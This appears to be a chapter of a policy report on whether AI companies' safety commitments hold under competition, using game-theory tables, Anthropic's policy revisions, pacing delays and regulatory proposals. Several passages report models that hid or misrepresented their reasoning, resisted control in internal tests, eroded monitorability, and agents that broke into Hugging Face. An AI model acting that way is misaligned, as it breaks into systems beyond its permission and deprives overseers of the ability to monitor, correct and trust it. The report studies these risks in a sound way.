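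The companies' response to the loss of monitorability is less developed than their response to any other finding. This loss harms nobody directly, so it is easy to accept in a single launch. But OpenAI needs monitoring to notice the deception and overreach that would justify cancelling a launch. If later models are harder to monitor, a future GPT-6.1 might reach its launch date with the same faults and better test results.

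## Do safety requirements survive competition?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had a very strong model on sale. It would face a harder choice if a rival were about to overtake it. The argument that safety rules will give way under such pressure goes like this:

1. Safeguards cost a company time and users.
2. When one company delays, its rivals gain.
3. Each company writes its own safety rules and can rewrite them.
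4. Therefore, a company will relax its rules when keeping them would let a rival get ahead.

### Are the premises true?

Safeguards take time and drive away users, but so far developers have been able to bear both. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It expects later safeguards to be much harder to put in place. RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" according to the RAND report that Anthropic cites. Whether safety requirements survive competition is therefore likely to matter more as models improve.

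How much rivals gain from a delay depends on how close they are. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week delay. But rivals are sometimes delayed too. In late June 2026, government action was keeping both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 from the public, so neither company could take full advantage of the other's delay.

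Investors don't always punish a delay either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the company had postponed training its next model. Many things can move a share price in one day, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

Companies write their own safety rules, but state law now penalises large developers that break their published frameworks, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release. A company can still change its framework before launching a model.

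Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because a company gains by relaxing its rules only if the advantage outweighs the resulting trouble.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model whose safeguards need another month of work. Each can wait or launch now. In this table, higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first.

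| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A launches** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by launching and 3 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 2 by launching and 1 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by launching, and the same is true for B. Both therefore launch and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

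Now suppose that launching without the safeguards also costs a company *c*, through incidents, lost customers or penalties. Launching alone is then worth 4 − *c*, and launching together is worth 2 − *c*. Waiting is better against a rival that waits if 3 > 4 − *c*, and against a rival that launches if 1 > 2 − *c*. Both conditions reduce to

*c* > 1.

If *c* is 0.5, both companies still launch. If it is 1.5, both wait, and neither needs to trust the other.

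The cost *c* may also depend on what the rival does, because customers may leave a careless company only if they can switch to a more careful one. Suppose *c* is 1.5 when the rival waits but 0.5 when the rival launches too. If the rival waits, a company gets 2.5 from launching and 3 from waiting. If the rival launches, it gets 1.5 from launching and 1 from waiting. Each company then does best by copying the other, so either one can lead both to wait or both to launch.

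Companies also compete over many launches. A company that breaks an understanding to wait gains 1 point once, but loses 1 point in every later round if its rival stops waiting too. This threat of retaliation works only if the rival can see what happened and there are later rounds that matter. A company that expected its next model to automate AI research might think one win would settle the contest.

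The most serious limitation is that *c* includes only the company's own losses. An engineered epidemic could do far more damage than any company could pay for. So *c* can stay below 1 even when the expected harm to everyone else is enormous, especially if investigators would struggle to trace the harm to the model.

### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

The best evidence that rules bend is Anthropic's rewriting of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The old policy implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped that language. According to GovAI, it also made these changes:

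- Protection against theft by states, at roughly RAND's fourth security level, became a recommendation to the whole industry.
- Anthropic no longer specified safeguards two capability levels ahead, only for the next one.
- It no longer promised a full argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. It therefore weakened its promises about future models more than its protections for current ones.

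Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Speaking to TIME, an executive also questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

There were other reasons too. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, the tests left it in a "zone of ambiguity". In biology, quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory trials finished after more powerful models had arrived. Meanwhile, Washington had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth.

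GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company that can carry on after reporting a high risk has less reason to understate it.

#### How firm was the old promise?

The pledge always had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival approaching a global catastrophe. The 2024 version broadened the exception to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. GovAI notes that this exception was in a footnote, that many people thought the pledge was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

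Critics saw the change as a broken promise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that some outsiders now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. GovAI worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit pledge to pause would have brought public scrutiny, but Anthropic might face much less if it published a report that the risk was too high and then justified the launch.

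GovAI nevertheless became more positive, because it thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. It also said Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind, for example by requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. Competition therefore does not explain why Anthropic left out such a requirement, though it does explain why the company might not meet the strictest security standard on its own.

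The timing supports the argument that companies loosen safety rules under competition. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused and less careful developers pulled ahead. It changed the rule because it expected the rule to become too burdensome. In April, Anthropic clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit. It may well do so, but outsiders cannot hold it to an optional pause.

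### Clauses about competitors

Version 3.0 replaced the general pledge with promises that depend on other developers. The two promises that could require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
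| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the pressure to launch is greatest. They would work better in the version of the game where each company does best by copying the other. But if every company waits for strong evidence that the others are being careful, they could all stay careless while keeping their promises.

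OpenAI can relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release, as long as it stays more protective than that rival. If several companies adopted the same rule, the least careful developer would determine how far the others could relax theirs.

The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. Some had made their pledges conditional on what competitors do. One of the institute's reviewers described this as a "moving goalpost".

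### Shorter tests and late reports

A company can also do less safety work without changing its rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with months previously. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. The lawsuits over GPT-4o make a similar allegation. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that outside testers were still short of time in 2026.

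Companies sometimes published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling that first release experimental, but did not publish a safety report until April. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's rule on transparency reports now makes it harder to delay or skip a report, but the state's law sets no minimum time for testing.

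Shorter testing periods can have causes other than competition. Automation can make tests faster, and a model may be ready for outside testers only just before launch. But a framework that specifies which tests to run, and not how long testers must have, allows a company to rush the testing.

### Delays that cost something

Some safety requirements have held even when a rival stood to benefit. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026, while Anthropic was selling Fable 5. OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 before OpenAI had a replacement ready. Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

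These decisions show that competition does not always override safety requirements. They are consistent with the game if *c* was high. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could expect another incident to drive away customers, prompt official investigations and perhaps lead to a government order like the one against Fable 5. The cases are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a danger that had not yet caused it public embarrassment, such as a gradual loss of monitorability.

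### The "race to the top"

Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. In his "race to the top", a company shows that a safeguard is practical, and others copy it because employees and customers want it. For example, he says Anthropic asks people who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

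There is some evidence that AI companies follow each other in adopting safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and some companies have since added classifiers for biological weapons. California, New York and the EU later required frameworks by law. It is unclear from these examples how much of the change came from competition for staff, and the Future of Life Institute's findings suggest that companies can also follow each other in relaxing promises.

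Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence when it leads, but that building a leading model also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to improve safety but also to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the safety gains justify the faster race.

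Some numbers help to show what they disagree about. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests that a careful company might think AI has an 80% chance of going well if it gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If it has an even chance of winning, staying in the race gives

(50% × 80%) + (50% × 60%) = 70%.

If the company drops out, the chance is 60%, so it should stay. But if dropping out would also slow the race enough to raise the others' chance to 75%, it should drop out. The case for staying therefore depends on how much the company's presence speeds up its rivals and on how much safer it is than they are, which it is badly placed to judge.

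### How much does a six-week delay achieve?

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and better protection for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He promised to extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

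Both could be right because they measure different things. Anthropic could lose much of its lead over a competitor during a six-week delay. But its researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so they may make up most of the lost time once pretraining starts.

Anthropic's other experiment may have a larger effect. The company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The estimates below assume that developers keep waiting as AI takes over more of its own development.

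| Wait before research use | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | Not reported |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others come from Lifland. Both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model, so their estimates do not independently confirm each other. According to Gould and Bostock, the waiting period achieves little because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

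In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland is less critical, and sees value in practising a method that developers could later apply for longer.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that a delay is real. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably speak out about a fake pause. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could settle the question if they can see its computing schedule and are free to report on it.

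### Employees' warnings

Competition also worries people inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier (2026)*, a statement that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

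On November 24, Axios published a more alarming account, Mills's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), based on more than two dozen sources. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees reportedly no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees who knew about the models feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

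OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and cited delays in pretraining. Six days later, Amodei announced the details.

The sources are anonymous and make up a small share of the companies' staff, so the report does not show how common their views are. Its account of hidden reasoning fits what OpenAI published about Astra, but the employees' fear about executives is harder to assess because it concerns decisions the executives have not yet made.

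#### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people at the companies want to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills reports that a company could still sell products based on these models for business, science or mathematics. For example, a customer might be able to submit a mathematical problem and receive a proof, but not give the model any other task. This restriction would make misuse and distillation much harder.

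However, as Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model. An internal model can also speed up the company's own research. In the game above, two companies could appear to wait while racing in private, and the public would know less about how capable their models were.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed nearly the opposite rule, that a company must make a model public before using it for AI research. That would stop a company from building a secret lead. But it would also reward releasing a dangerous model early, since the company could not otherwise use it to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, understands the aim but fears the incentives would be "too perverse".

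### Limits that bind everyone

If each company is willing to wait but fears that its rivals won't, a common rule could help all of them. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, that democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In 2023, he had thought such a slowdown made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

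His November essay turned this into an outline for legislation with five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators would check each company's safety practices.
- Developers would observe the 60- to 90-day wait before using a stronger model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen it.
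- The government could block the training or release of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei wants this federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

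OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. One possible way to measure progress for such limits is perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text (lower is better). A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing between eight equally likely tokens.

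In early December, Anthropic shared relative perplexity figures for its own models. Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as one of several measures, but it would not be enough alone, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Companies would also have to test their models on the same text and adjust for differences in how the models split it into tokens.

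Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. He doubts that regulators can avoid disputed judgements about whether a particular model is safe enough, since the science of risk assessment is still weak. A cap would not require those judgements, but inspectors would need to know what each company's chips were doing.

Any common limit depends on detecting violations. In the game, suppose a company that launches early faces a penalty of 2. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, the expected penalty is only 0.5, and launching early is still the better choice. If inspectors raise the chance to 75%, the expected penalty is 1.5, and waiting is better. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), calls recent voluntary slowdowns a good first step but wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

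### Objections to common limits

The companies that propose these rules could benefit from them. Leading developers can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors, and slower development might protect their position. Critics had already made this accusation over Fable 5's hidden limits. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse his company of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to serve its own interests.

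A self-interested proposal can still be right, and some of these rules would hurt the leaders most. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would have little effect on a company that is far behind. Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence, even if they comply with the new law. Expensive testing requirements deserve more suspicion. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, and legislators could write that into the law.

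Another objection is that the companies give up little by offering their support. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed some option to slow or pause. The Future of Life Institute found that every such call was conditional on several well-resourced companies stopping together under verifiable terms, in several countries including the United States and China. The proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Anthropic has since taken some steps alone, but they are far smaller than the slowdown it wants from everyone.

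The companies cannot easily agree on those terms among themselves. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Giving the government more power is also risky, as the order against Fable 5 showed, so he wants a defined process for deciding to block a model.

A limit in the United States would also leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Amodei thinks American companies have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports tighter controls on chip exports to preserve it. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

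Forecasters do not expect a long slowdown. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that in December, a panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay, by a year or more, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work.
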